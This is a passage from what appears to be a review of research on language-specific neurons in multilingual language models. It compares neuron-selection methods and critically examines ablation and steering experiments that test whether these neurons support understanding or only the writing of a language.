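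The same split appeared in models with eight and nine billion parameters, which could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a poor grasp of such text is unlikely to explain it. A neuron labelled "Hindi" may therefore be responding to Devanagari letters or to the tokens they form, as one would expect of a spoke that reads Hindi. The result is weaker evidence about shared meaning, because LAPE selected these neurons for being selective, and the experiment does not show what the other 99 per cent have in common across scripts.

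Shared characters may also explain the neurons that Chinese and Japanese have in common, as Tang and colleagues suggest. But they can't explain every overlap between languages, and a language's prominence in training seems to matter too. In Qwen3-4B, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese, the distribution-aware method found that English shared neurons most often with Chinese. In the other two models, English shared them most often with French and Spanish.

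### How far the lists agree

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) criticise both the zero threshold and the dependence on a set of languages. Their alternative counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile instead of zero, and scores each language separately. The neurons it selected overlapped little with those selected by LAPE. However, a score based on a single language, such as French, can't show that the neuron behaves differently in other languages.

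LAPE and the distribution-aware method also disagree, even on the same model and the same seven languages. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B and the newer method selected 2,972 single-language ones, but only 989 were on both lists, which is 22 per cent of the first and 33 per cent of the second. This overlap is still far above chance, since two random lists of these lengths would share about 30 neurons. The 989 also had the most selective effects when the researchers intervened on them. Both methods seem to find a core of clearly selective neurons, but the status of a much larger number depends on the definition.

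Which neurons are found depends mainly on what researchers mean by a difference between languages, and less on small technical choices. When the researchers replaced their overlap formula with other measures of how distinguishable two distributions are, they got almost the same neurons, with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.92. Measures that also give higher scores to large differences in activation produced quite different lists, with a similarity of 0.47 to 0.58.

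### Why selective firing doesn't establish selective function

All of these methods measure a neuron's activation but not the effect of that activation. A neuron might activate strongly only for French but matter little because its value vector is too short, later layers don't use the vector's direction, or another neuron adds nearly the same vector. Conversely, a neuron that fires equally often in every language might matter most for French if the model has substitutes for it in the other languages.

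Firing rates also don't distinguish a spoke from a separate store of meaning. A neuron that makes French articles such as "le" and "la" more likely could fire exactly as often in each language as one that helps the model work out what a French sentence means, and LAPE would give them the same score.

A label based on when a neuron fires can also leave out part of what the neuron does. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that switching off neurons selective for computer code reduced accuracy on mathematical reasoning by 17.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and 16.0 in Mistral-7B, even though the maths problems were in English, not code.

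Earlier research gives mixed results on how much selective units matter to a neural network. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks whose units were highly selective for one class of input generalised no better than others, and sometimes worse. Removing one language model's well-known "sentiment neuron" had little effect on how well the model detected sentiment. But in another study, removing units that were selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that removing a unit selective for one class sometimes impairs the recognition of a different class. Researchers can reasonably use selective firing to find candidate neurons, but they still have to test what each one does.

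Some researchers select neurons by an estimate of their function. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) ranks neurons by their contribution to the model's output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranks them first by activation multiplied by gradient, a rough estimate of how much the prediction depends on each neuron, and then by the difference in activation between languages. Removing the neurons selected by either ranking affected languages unequally, but the direction of the asymmetry reversed between the two. The selection method can therefore change what researchers conclude from an ablation, even on the same model.

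## How selective is the damage when one language's neurons are switched off?

To test what a language's neurons do, researchers ablate them and see what gets worse. When they measure the harm as a rise in prediction loss, almost all of it falls on the target language. When they grade the text the model writes, they find more harm to other languages. The amount of harm also depends heavily on the value they substitute for each neuron's activation.

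### An early damage matrix

Tang and colleagues set the activations of the neurons they had found with LAPE to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In Llama-2 7B, the large increases were in the language whose neurons had been switched off. This result depended on how they chose the neurons. When they ranked neurons by average activation instead of firing rate, ablating the Indonesian ones also harmed Spanish. With LAPE, the damage was similarly selective in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. The clearest exception was Chinese and Japanese, which share many neurons, so ablating either language's neurons also harmed the other.

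The researchers also tested Llama-2 70B's written answers. They translated general questions into six languages, leaving out mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Each column of the table covers questions in one language. The first row gives the intact model's grades, and the rows below it show how many points the grades rose or fell when the researchers switched off a set of neurons.

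| Neurons off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
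| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Every language scored lowest when its own neurons were switched off. Chinese, for example, fell from 4.30 to 2.46. But the damage to other languages was also considerable. On average, a language lost about 1.4 points when its own neurons were off and 0.6 when another language's were. Switching off the French neurons lowered Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, which might be because the two languages are closely related. That can't explain why switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered Spanish by 1.02 points and French by 1.00, slightly more than the 0.96 that Vietnamese itself lost.

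Generation is a harsher test than prediction in one respect, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas in a perplexity measurement it always sees the correct preceding text. The grades for generated text are also noisier than perplexity, and the scores were low even before any neurons were switched off. Still, these results don't support the idea that each list of neurons serves only one language.

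### Much larger damage, confined to one language

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee report a far cleaner pattern in *Decodable But Not Detachable* (August 2026). They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code in three models. For each neuron, they divided its average absolute activation on each kind of text by the total for all four. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each.

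They left out the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, because ablating those harms everything. Then they zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for one kind of text. They defined the damage to language d from ablating the neurons of language d′ as

damage(d′ → d) = loss on d without the neurons of d′ − loss on d without a random set of the same size

The table gives the averages, counting code as a language.

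| Model | Neurons ablated per language | Damage to own language (nats) | Damage to other languages (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,017 | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4,587 | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,175 | 3.37 | +0.006 |

A rise of 1.82 nats multiplies perplexity by about 6, and a rise of 3.37 nats multiplies it by about 29. The largest single rise is in Mistral-7B, where ablating the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. The same ablation raised the loss on English by 0.013 nats, which increases perplexity by about 1 per cent. The negative averages in the last column mean that the loss on other languages rose slightly less than it did after a random ablation. That makes sense if a random set includes some neurons that every language uses.

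The researchers also report a ratio of own-language to other-language damage as high as 595 to 1. This figure deserves little weight because the denominator is so close to zero that a tiny change in it would change the ratio enormously.

Sharp damage doesn't mean that the ablated neurons respond to only one language. At most 1.14 per cent of a model's neurons had a share above 0.6 for any kind of text, while the four ablated sets together make up about 8 per cent. At least six in seven of the ablated neurons therefore had a share of 0.6 or less. The most selective neurons seem to matter most, since ablating only the top 0.5 per cent in Mistral-7B already did 6.09 nats of damage to Chinese. The damage to English built up more gradually in all three models, which suggests that English depends on a wider spread of neurons.

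Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more heavily on their language neurons. But they tested only one model of each size, each from a different developer, so differences in training data could also explain the result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese text by only 0.57 nats. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a model trained on a lot of Chinese may depend less on a small group of neurons for it, as all three models do for English.

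### Why languages but not academic subjects?

The same researchers used questions in English to look for neurons tied to four subject areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.6 for any subject. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' activations, identified the subject more than 85 per cent of the time. A model can therefore contain readable information about a subject without devoting particular neurons to it.

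Ablation gave a less clear result. Removing the neurons with the highest shares for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 0.12 to 0.18 on average, and on other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. This contrast is much weaker than the one between languages, though calling the matrices "flat", as the abstract does, goes too far.

The researchers attribute the difference to how training changes a model. After each batch of text, training adjusts parameters in ways that would have improved the model's predictions. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so Chinese text mostly adjusts parameters that English text leaves alone, and over billions of tokens some neurons end up being used mainly for Chinese. Biology and physics texts share most of their vocabulary and all of their grammar, so they keep adjusting the same parameters. On this account, selective neurons form where the training data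 divides into separate sets of tokens.

This would fit the semantic hub hypothesis, because it ties selective neurons to a text's form and shared neurons to its subject. But the explanation came after the results, and the researchers didn't test it by training models on data with more or less overlap to see whether the neurons changed.

Programming languages offer a partial check, because some of them share a lot of vocabulary. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to English and eleven programming languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating 400 neurons per language mostly harmed the target language. Ablating more usually widened the gap between that language and the others, but the gap stayed small for C# and Java. The hidden states for these two languages were also the most closely aligned with those for other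 programming languages.

The separation was weaker still in CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further, mainly on code. Only English had neurons whose removal clearly hurt it more than the other languages. When Kargaran and colleagues switched off more than 12,500 neurons for one programming language, the damage to others was sometimes greater than the damage to the target.

These results fit the explanation based on training data, but they would also fit a model that groups languages by what their programs do. C# and Java have similar keywords but also similar concepts, such as classes and methods.

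### Code neurons also matter for mathematics

Removing the neurons selective for code lowered the three models' accuracy on arithmetic problems in plain English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. If selective neurons only carried text in and out of a shared space, removing the ones for code should have done little harm to these problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 150 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in English.

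| Neurons off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Switching off Qwen's code neurons lowers its score by 17.3 points compared with switching off random neurons, but by 12 points compared with the intact model. The figures differ because the random ablation happened to raise Qwen's score. The researchers call their Qwen figures "conservative" for this reason, but the higher baseline somewhat inflates the loss.

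Llama's Chinese neurons are harder to explain. According to the abstract, the damage to mathematics from removing the Spanish or Chinese neurons is "at or below random", unlike the damage from removing the code neurons. In Llama, however, removing the Chinese neurons lowered the score by 10 points more than removing random ones did. The difference is only 15 questions, roughly twice the standard error if the two runs are independent, so it could be chance. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as real and suggest that Llama's training data included more Chinese mathematics. If so, we would expect an even larger effect in Qwen, but the drop there was 1.3 points.

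Surprisingly, removing the English neurons barely changed Qwen's and Mistral's scores on these English questions, although it lowered Llama's by 13.3 points.

The code neurons might perform calculations, but they might also handle notation. Solutions to word problems contain digits, equals signs and brackets, which are common in Python and rare in ordinary prose. The researchers compared code only with three human languages, so their selection would pick out neurons for any kind of formal notation. Those neurons would still be a spoke, though a broader one than the word "code" implies.

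*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) selected neurons differently and found evidence for shared calculation. The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, it used pairs of almost identical problems, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the answer. A neuron that responds only to the presence of mathematical notation would activate equally for both problems and so rank low.

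Formal tasks, which included arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of Python programs, shared more of their top neurons with one another (14.2 per cent on average) than with other kinds of task (3.1 per cent). Disrupting the neurons for one formal task lowered accuracy by 32 points on other formal tasks and by 3 points on language, physical and social tasks. Some of the arithmetic problems used only number words, so notation can't fully explain the overlap. But several of the Python programs involved sums, so part of the overlap between code and arithmetic may exist because both tasks require arithmetic.

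If code neurons do help with calculation, they aren't pure spokes, but that doesn't make them a separate store of meaning for code. A neuron that is most active for Python but also helps solve a problem in English behaves as a partly selective unit in a shared hub would.

### English and Chinese under the newer method

The damage matrices from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* look different for the two languages whose neuron lists changed most. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the loss on Wikipedia text by an average of 1.20 nats for the target language and 0.006 for the others.

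Replacing the 188 English neurons raised English loss by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia and 1.87 on FLORES+, a set of translated sentences. The increases were similar in the much larger Llama-3.1 70B, at 1.49 and 1.76 nats.

Replacing the 27 neurons that separate Chinese from all six other languages raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01 nats. Replacing the 232 neurons that Chinese shares only with Japanese raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24 nats on Wikipedia and 1.12 on FLORES+, and the loss on Japanese by 0.92 and 0.89. Chinese and Japanese therefore form a single block in the damage matrix, whereas two separate sets of neurons would have produced a simple diagonal.

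This matters for interpreting the 8.58 nats in Mistral-7B. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test Japanese, and some of their Chinese neurons might also serve Japanese. The near-zero damage to English and Spanish doesn't show how languages they didn't test would be affected.

The results also only partly fit the account from training data. Chinese and Japanese share characters and have many neurons in common, as that account predicts. French and Spanish share an alphabet and many word fragments, but most of their neurons are separate. Replacing the Spanish-only neurons raised the loss on Spanish by 1.84 nats, more than for any other language in this model.

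### What the ablated neurons are set to

These figures depend on the replacement value. The researchers repeated the experiment with zeros as the replacement, and the table compares the two sets of results for some of the languages. It covers single-language neurons in Llama-3.1 8B, with damage measured on Wikipedia text.

| Language | Average activation, own language | Average activation, other languages | Damage when set to zero | Damage when set to other-language average |
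| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| French | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Indonesian | 1.05 | −0.04 | 0.419 | 0.605 |

Zeroing the English neurons has almost no effect on English, because many of them are nearly inactive on English text. Replacing their activations with the average from other languages turns them on, so the 1.47 nats don't measure how much worse the model's English gets without them.

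The researchers' figures for Spanish and French don't support their claim that the two methods give fairly similar results for languages other than English. The explanation for English doesn't apply either, because Spanish neurons are strongly active on Spanish text and average close to zero on other languages. Setting them to zero or to that average should therefore have much the same effect, yet one does eleven times the damage of the other. Perhaps a few neurons are responsible. About 2 per cent of the Spanish neurons have a negative average on Spanish text, and like the English ones they may be active for other languages. If so, much of the 1.84 nats also comes from switching on neurons that are normally quiet.

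Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages can give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units involved in grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. Across different kinds of agreement, the damage from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were very close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero.

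Counterfactual ablation is more disruptive than setting neurons to zero or to their average activations. It gives each neuron the value it would have had on a similar input with a different correct answer, so when the model processes "86 + 15", the neuron gets its activation from "86 + 16". Han and colleagues prefer this method because a neuron may rarely take the value zero, so the damage from zeroing it may have little to do with its normal role. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for averages and 6.2 for zeros. On English grammar and vocabulary tasks, the drops were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5 points, respectively.

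Zeroing neurons, setting them to average values and setting them to counterfactual values all harmed tasks of the same kind much more than tasks of other kinds, so the selectivity doesn't depend on the method. The size of the damage does, because a counterfactual value pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Zeroing is a better test of whether the model needs a neuron, while a counterfactual value is a better test of whether the neuron can push the model towards a wrong answer. You therefore can't tell much about which language has the more important neurons by comparing 8.58 nats of damage from zeroing in one study with 1.47 nats from averages in another.

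### Why the random baseline matters

Removing thousands of neurons can harm a model whichever ones they are. In the study of grammatical agreement, setting the selected units to their averages lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent, and doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent. Just over a quarter of the drop was therefore specific to the selected units.

Le and Li found the same problem with languages in Llama-2 7B. GPT-4o graded the model's English answers at 3.23 out of 10 before any ablation. Zeroing the English neurons that their CRANE method identified lowered the score to 1.64, but zeroing a random set of the same size lowered it to 2.10, about 70 per cent of that drop. Zeroing the English neurons that LAPE identified did less harm than zeroing random ones, with a score of 3.04, and zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons slightly raised the score for Chinese. Random ablation isn't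 always this destructive. It had a negligible effect on perplexity in the three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) examines, and it hardly changed the grades for Llama-2 70B.

A random set of the same size may still be too lenient a comparison when researchers replace activations with the average from other languages. They select neurons whose activations differ between languages, so the replacement moves these neurons further than most. The distribution-aware study controls for this by taking random neurons from the same layers and moving each one by as many standard deviations as the selected neuron it is paired with. Changing the random neurons raised the loss on the target language by 0.013 nats, and on other languages by just as much, while changing the selected neurons raised the target-language loss by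 1.20 nats. The researchers repeated the control with three different random sets, and the results are strong evidence that the damage depends on which neurons change.

Armstrong and colleagues used only one random set per model. That hardly matters for an effect of 8.58 nats, but it makes differences of a few points on 150 mathematics questions less certain.

### Damage to wording or to meaning?

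Prediction loss on Chinese text depends only on the probability the model gives each actual next token. Suppose a model gives the correct Chinese token a probability of 0.5. After an ablation, it gives that token 0.0005 and puts nearly all the probability on an English token with the same meaning. The loss on that token rises by 6.9 nats, even though the model still has the right concept. The 8.58 nats in Mistral-7B could come from this kind of switch to English, from a failure to understand Chinese, or from both.

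Switching off a language's neurons can disrupt the written form of an answer while leaving its meaning largely intact. Tang and colleagues asked Llama-2 70B in Simplified Chinese to imagine reaching the top of Mount Everest and to describe the feelings and the view. With its Simplified Chinese neurons off, the model still described a climber excited to stand on the summit, but it wrote in Traditional characters, repeated a sentence in English, and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. This is a single example, so it can't show how often this happens.

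*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* reports similar errors from zeroing the neurons that LAPE linked to Hindi both when the words were in their normal order and when they were not. Llama-3.2-1B began to mix scripts within words and to switch language abruptly. Its perplexity on Hindi rose by a factor of 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons.

In another experiment, they took neurons that LAPE selected for Hindi in its own script but not in the Latin alphabet, and set them to their average values on English text. The model then wrote fluent English, yet perplexity fell to 0.31 times its normal level, which would usually indicate an improvement. It is unclear why it fell, since a preference for English should make a Hindi text less probable, and in Llama-3-8B the same kind of change raised perplexity to 7.74 times normal. Neither result shows whether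 the model still understood the Hindi.

Loss can also rise because a model has lost some knowledge of the text's subject. *Isolating Culture Neurons* separates neurons linked to a culture from those linked to its language. Zeroing the neurons linked only to the culture raised perplexity on texts about that culture by about three quarters as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. French Wikipedia contains a lot about France, so a rise in loss on French text may partly reflect lost cultural knowledge.

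Ordinary text usually stays in one language, so predicting it corresponds to the A-to-A task in the toy networks. Worse performance on such a task can't show whether the model has lost a reader, a writer or a store.

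## Is understanding lost, or only the ability to write the language?

If a model's Vietnamese neurons only help it write Vietnamese, ablating them should damage its written answers but not its scores on tests that need no writing, such as multiple-choice questions. Several studies include such a test, although most were designed to answer a different question.

### Choosing a label and giving an answer

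Mondal and colleagues tried to improve models' performance in languages they handle badly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on two tasks in English, then tested them in other languages while changing the activations of each language's neurons. Overall accuracy gains were below one point, and fine-tuning the language neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random ones.

One of the changes they tried was setting the neurons to zero. The two tasks require different kinds of answer. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classification head, an extra layer that researchers add to the model, picks one of these three labels, so the model writes nothing. In XQuAD, the model reads a passage and a question, and gives the exact words from the passage that answer the question.

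The table shows scores before and after zeroing the neurons that LAPE found for each language. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, while F1 also counts partial overlap. Mondal and colleagues tested Urdu only on XNLI and Chinese only on XQuAD.

| Model | Language | XNLI accuracy | XQuAD exact match | XQuAD F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 80.5 → 79.8 | 41 → 32 | 73.5 → 69.2 |
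| Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 75.0 → 74.4 | 38 → 23 | 64.1 → 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Urdu | 70.0 → 68.5 | | |
| Llama 3.1 | Chinese | | 56 → 33 | 77.5 → 63.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 80.5 → 79.2 | 39 → 13 | 74.6 → 45.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 76.1 → 74.9 | 38 → 22 | 66.9 → 51.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Urdu | 66.8 → 66.9 | | |
| Mistral Nemo | Chinese | | 47 → 14 | 74.9 → 53.3 |

On average, XNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points and exact match on XQuAD by 20.

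Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing language-specific neurons "did not significantly degrade performance". That is true of XNLI, and mostly true of XQuAD when they chose the neurons with their own percentile method, where five of the six exact-match scores changed by a point or less. But with LAPE's neurons, all six XQuAD scores fell, and Mistral Nemo lost two thirds of its exact matches in Vietnamese. They also write that setting neurons to a low value, the 10th percentile of their activations, does more harm than setting them to zero. For LAPE's Hindi neurons, however, zero did more harm in both models. Llama's Chinese scores are identical to the decimal under both settings, so one pair may be a copying error.

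Mondal and colleagues think the two tasks differ so much because the neurons help with the task as well as the language, so overwriting them removes information the model needs. But XNLI is a task too, and a model can't do it in Vietnamese without understanding some Vietnamese. The other explanation is that zeroing mainly damages the route to the output, which matters much less when a classification head supplies the answer.

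Some of the Chinese results suggest that the model loses only the ability to write the language. When the researchers fixed Mistral Nemo's Chinese neurons at their average value for Chinese text, exact match fell from 47 to 24, but F1 fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. The model evidently still found roughly the right words but got some details wrong. When they fixed the neurons at the 90th percentile instead, exact match fell to zero and F1 to 61.6.

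F1 fell a good deal under zeroing, though, so small slips of form can't fully explain the drop. But a correct answer in English would usually score zero on either measure. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports some coherent replies in the wrong language after an ablation on the output side, but Mondal and colleagues don't show what the wrong XQuAD answers looked like. They also don't specify whether the model writes out its answer or only marks its start and end in the passage. If it only marks positions, the drop on XQuAD would have to come from worse reading.

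XQuAD may also simply be harder than XNLI. An XNLI classifier trained on 100,000 pairs of English sentences might get by on a few familiar words, but finding an exact phrase in a long passage takes more than that. Severe damage can still show up in XNLI scores. Setting the neurons from the percentile method to their 10th percentile cut Mistral Nemo's Vietnamese score from 80.5 to 40.7, not far above the 33.3 expected from guessing. But those neurons weren't selected for responding differently to Vietnamese, and the researchers ran no random ablations on either task. The XNLI scores make it hard to believe that a model needs its LAPE neurons to understand short Vietnamese sentences, though we can't tell from the XQuAD scores what it does need them for.

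### Multiple-choice reading

Belebele provides a better comparison. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, translated into many languages. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 47.0 per cent across seven languages, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers then replaced the activations of one language's neurons with those neurons' average activations in the other languages.

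| Model | Neurons from | Belebele, own language | Belebele, others | MGSM, own language | MGSM, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | LAPE | −2.75 | −0.07 | −6.96 | −0.88 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Distribution-aware method | −4.94 | +0.02 | −9.44 | −0.18 |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | −2.46 | −0.14 | −3.60 | −0.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Distribution-aware method | −5.56 | −0.15 | −7.76 | +0.40 |

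The figures are changes in percentage points. MGSM consists of school maths problems in several languages. It separates reading from writing less well than Belebele does because, although its answers are numbers, a model that works through a French problem step by step has to write some French.

On Belebele, some understanding is lost in the language whose neurons were targeted. If those neurons only helped the model write French, for example, intervening on them wouldn't produce this result unless the test scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its wording. The loss is modest, though. Llama-3.1 8B kept more than three quarters of its margin over guessing, even though the intervention more than tripled its perplexity.

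The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the replacement values can again switch on neurons that are normally quiet. The test format also affects the score. With a different prompt, Gurgurov and colleagues got between 73 and 85 per cent from the same model in five of the seven languages. The baseline of 47 per cent therefore greatly understates what the model understands, and a change in how well it handles the format could be mistaken for a change in comprehension.

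### Choosing neurons by their contribution

Le and Li criticise LAPE for treating selective firing as a sign of importance. Their method, CRANE, instead takes the score of a prediction and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the parts that produced it, keeping the total the same. Each neuron's share is its relevance to that prediction.

Repeating this over many texts gives every neuron a distribution of relevance values for each language. CRANE then looks for neurons whose distribution has high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others:

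kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

R is the neuron's relevance, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest would have a kurtosis of about 98. The measure therefore favours neurons that matter a lot but rarely. A neuron that contributed steadily to every Vietnamese sentence could be more important and still be left off the list, which is odd for a method meant to find the neurons a language needs.

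Le and Li zeroed the selected neurons in Llama-2 7B and gave the model three multiple-choice tests. MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese both cover academic subjects, and the third test was Belebele in Vietnamese. The first row of the table gives the intact model's scores, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Neurons off | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
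| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (score) | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, CRANE | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 |
| Chinese, CRANE | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Random, same number as Chinese | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Random, same number as Vietnamese | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

Le and Li describe CRANE's neurons as selective but not exclusive, meaning that each set matters most for its own language but also contributes to the others. The Vietnamese set fits this best. Without it, the model does slightly worse than guessing in Vietnamese, a much larger loss than random ablation causes. But "not exclusive" understates the effect on other languages, since the same ablation removes half of the model's margin over guessing in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. It hurts English almost as much as removing the English neurons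 does.

The Chinese set doesn't fit this pattern. Removing it lowered the score on the Chinese test less than removing random neurons did, and it lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese one. Le and Li write that CRANE consistently beats both LAPE and random selection on their measure of selectivity, which combines the loss in the target language with the worst loss elsewhere. For Chinese, however, CRANE scores 0.078 and random selection scores 0.153.

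Another problem is that each language has a different test. Only the Vietnamese one tests understanding of a passage, so neurons that help the model find answers in passages in any language would look specific to Vietnamese. Belebele also exists in English and Chinese, and running it in all three languages would show whether this happened.

In this study, zeroing the neurons LAPE identified didn't reliably harm the model's comprehension of Vietnamese or its written answers. The LAPE row therefore shows no contrast between reading and writing, and it doesn't establish that comprehension survives without the Vietnamese neurons.

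Le and Li also zero the same CRANE neurons in Llama-2 7B Chat, a version of the model with further training for conversation. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese reading score by 12.0 points, but the English and Chinese scores by only 2.9 and 2.2. Removing the English neurons lowers the Vietnamese reading score by 7.0. Written Vietnamese, which GPT-4o graded out of 10, falls by 2.1 without the Vietnamese neurons and by 3.8 without the English ones. If the Vietnamese neurons mainly helped the model write, removing them should have hurt written Vietnamese more than removing the English ones did. This is only a hint that some of them help the model read, because the grader is noisy and there are no random ablations of the chat model for comparison.

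### Making a model change language

Researchers can also increase the activation of neurons specific to a language. If the model's output then keeps its meaning but changes language, those neurons influence the choice of language without encoding the content.

Llama-2 70B often replied to questions in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons specific to the expected language to their average for that language, and again had GPT-4 grade the content of the replies.

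| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the right language, before | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Share in the right language, after | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Grade for content, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Grade for content, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

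Apart from Spanish, the grades barely change, and Vietnamese gets slightly worse, although Tang and colleagues call the improvement in quality remarkable. The lack of change is more useful for judging understanding than an improvement would have been. When the model answered most Indonesian questions in some other language, it got much the same grade as when it answered nearly all of them in Indonesian. It had apparently understood the questions all along but failed to select the right language for its replies.

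Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1 8B reply in each of the 21 languages they studied. They asked it six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", and added to each of the target language's neurons its average activation in that language. With the largest set of neurons they tried, the model replied in the target language 43 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent when they also switched off the neurons of the question's language. Replacing the activations with the averages, as Tang and colleagues had done, gave only 33 and 43 per cent in the same two conditions. Both figures were for all the languages together, and the method worked better for languages with plenty of training text, such as German and Japanese, than for less common ones.

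When the model was asked 70 questions in English and one major language after another was switched off, it replied in others. Without English it sometimes used Spanish, French or Russian, and without English and French it used mainly Russian. This required setting the neurons to −1, because zero wasn't enough, and even then some replies were in English.

That persistence suggests that no single component determines which language the model writes in. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* examined how a model produces antonyms in several languages, and it also found many language-specific neurons but none that controlled the output language by itself. Some seemed to have narrow functions, such as handling grammatical forms in formal Arabic. Still, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models (2025)* found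 that a modest set of neurons can be enough to correct a model that drifts into the wrong language, and that a set chosen on one collection of prompts also works on another.

The clearest sign that the neurons carry an instruction about language comes from translation. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, amplified LAPE neurons for 18 languages in six models, setting each neuron's activation to its highest average over any single sentence in its language. They gave Qwen2.5 7B English sentences to translate, either naming Indonesian in the prompt or asking only for "the target language". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

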